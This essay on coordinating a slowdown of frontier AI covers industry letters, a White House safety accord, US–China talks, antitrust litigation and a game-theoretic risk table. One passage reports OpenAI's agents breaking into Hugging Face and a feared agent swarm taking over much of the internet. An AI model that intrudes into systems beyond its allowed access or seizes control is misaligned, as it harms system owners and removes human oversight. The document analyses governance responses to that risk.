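In June, Anthropic called for an option to pause but rejected a pause by one company alone. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The letter didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Its signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta AI.

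John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly because the letter helped create "common knowledge" that developers may need to coordinate. Such knowledge would help in a stag hunt, but the employees signed as individuals, so their signatures don't bind their employers.

Amodei had earlier wanted the option to slow down, and by September he wanted to use it. His stated reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

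His plan begins with embedded evaluators. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Altman, Musk and Hassabis responded favourably.

The companies would still need to decide what to limit. They could limit a measure of capability, as in OpenAI's proposed perplexity limit. The AI Futures Project also suggested requiring companies to devote a minimum share of computing power to safety work, or to produce a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough. Mowshowitz prefers safety cases, although they are harder to implement. A company could meet a computing quota by calling ordinary research "safety work".

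The companies shouldn't set the limit by themselves. Fudenberg and Koh show that, under some conditions, two firms can earn more by taking turns developing past the safety threshold than by pacing. Both firms would willingly keep such an agreement, even though it would be dangerous. An agreement is failing if capability keeps advancing faster than safety research, even when every member obeys its terms.

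### The White House Accord and talks with China

On 29 September, about two weeks after rejecting calls for regulation, President Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's main elements as internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

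Reuters reported in December that the companies must form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. The Accord could make the companies easier to observe, but none of the reported terms limits how fast they develop AI. Missing these deadlines would be a failure, and so, less obviously, would adopting standards that only describe what the companies already do.

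Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the framework binding. Without penalties, a company under pressure could stop cooperating when its promises became hard to keep.

The talks with China have produced even less that would slow a race. After a summit in September, the US government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. Trump said in November that he and President Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. Voice of America reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, though no written statement from the talks included it. The incident channel could still keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but only if both governments keep using it during a real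 incident.

### Would pacing protect the leaders?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei wants to help set the pace of a race his own company is winning. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson reportedly has similar doubts (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

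The objection that limits protect leading companies from competition is strong against rules with high fixed costs for small developers, but much weaker against limits that apply only to the most advanced developers. A leader that slows down can lose its lead, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the laggard may keep racing until it catches up. A company that wanted protection would prefer a rule that slowed the laggards too. Even so, a pact among all the leaders could save them money and spare them from competing, which is another reason for an outsider to set the limit.

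### Would a pact break competition law?

On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the case rests on public statements and press reports. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver, and Altman had written that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one.

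*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to companies agreeing to slow down together, but accept that each may slow down by itself. The suit puts developers in an awkward position, because the public assurances that build trust in a stag hunt can also serve as evidence of collusion.

Some cooperation may already be legal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) includes a debate over whether existing law can distinguish narrow safety cooperation from collusion or whether antitrust agencies need to give clearer guidance. Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suggests using section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government approve voluntary agreements between companies and gives the participants some antitrust protection. The consortium he proposes would share safety practices,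 pay for independent verification and enforce coordinated delays.

A new exemption looks unlikely, since Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would support one. If the law set the pace, companies would not need a private agreement. They can also admit assessors without agreeing on anything with their rivals.

### Could anyone verify a pact abroad?

American assessors can't inspect Chinese laboratories, and China could keep racing while American companies slowed. Supporters of a slowdown usually reply that the American companies are far enough ahead to slow down among themselves first.

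If only the American companies slow down, they can gain no more time for safety work than their lead over China. Suppose they are six months ahead and halve their speed while Chinese developers continue at full speed. China catches up after 12 months, in which the American companies have made six months of progress and gained six months for safety work. A gentler slowdown would take longer to use up the lead but would gain no more time in total. Unless China slows as well, a lead of 6 to 12 months is therefore too short for Amodei's "extra year or two", except at the top of that range, where it would give one year. China might slow somewhat without an agreement if its developers do depend on copying American models.

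Partial verification can be useful. A pact could begin by monitoring chips and large data centres, as MIRI suggests, though inspectors might miss small clusters. Unexplained purchases of chips or electricity would be a reason to ask questions, but not proof of cheating.

### Choosing for two developers and for five

Suppose that $\mu = 2$, $e = 1$ and each developer knows only its own capability. Suppose also that a pact requires developers to publish their capabilities and reduces the risk of disaster to 5% if everyone keeps it. Each developer decides independently whether to keep the pact, and a single defection restarts the race. This last assumption is pessimistic, because a defector far behind the leaders would be less dangerous.

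| Measure | Risk with two developers | Risk with five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 67% |
| Two developers merge | 0% | 60% |
| Enmity falls by half | 19% | 44% |
| Publication without a pact | 42% | 67% |
| Pact that each keeps with 80% probability | 18% | 47% |
| Pact that each keeps with 95% probability | 9% | 19% |

When two developers are competing, a merger ends the race but leaves one owner with no rival, and hostile states wouldn't agree to it. A pact is the better choice if it has a fair chance of holding. The developers should agree on its terms before publishing their capabilities, because publication alone makes the race more dangerous. Publishing is worthwhile if the pact has at least a 23% chance of holding.

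With five developers, one merger reduces the risk only slightly, and a voluntary pact reduces it about as much as halving enmity does. Inspections and penalties that raise each developer's reliability from 80% to 95% cut the risk by 28 percentage points, compared with 10 points when there are two developers. Binding rules are therefore more important in the larger race.

If one of the five developers is abroad and has only a 50% chance of keeping the pact, while the other four each have a 95% chance, the risk is 42%. Making the four domestic developers perfectly reliable would lower it to 36%, but raising the foreign developer's reliability to 80% would lower it to 27%. In this case, negotiating with the foreign government is worth more than tightening the rules at home.
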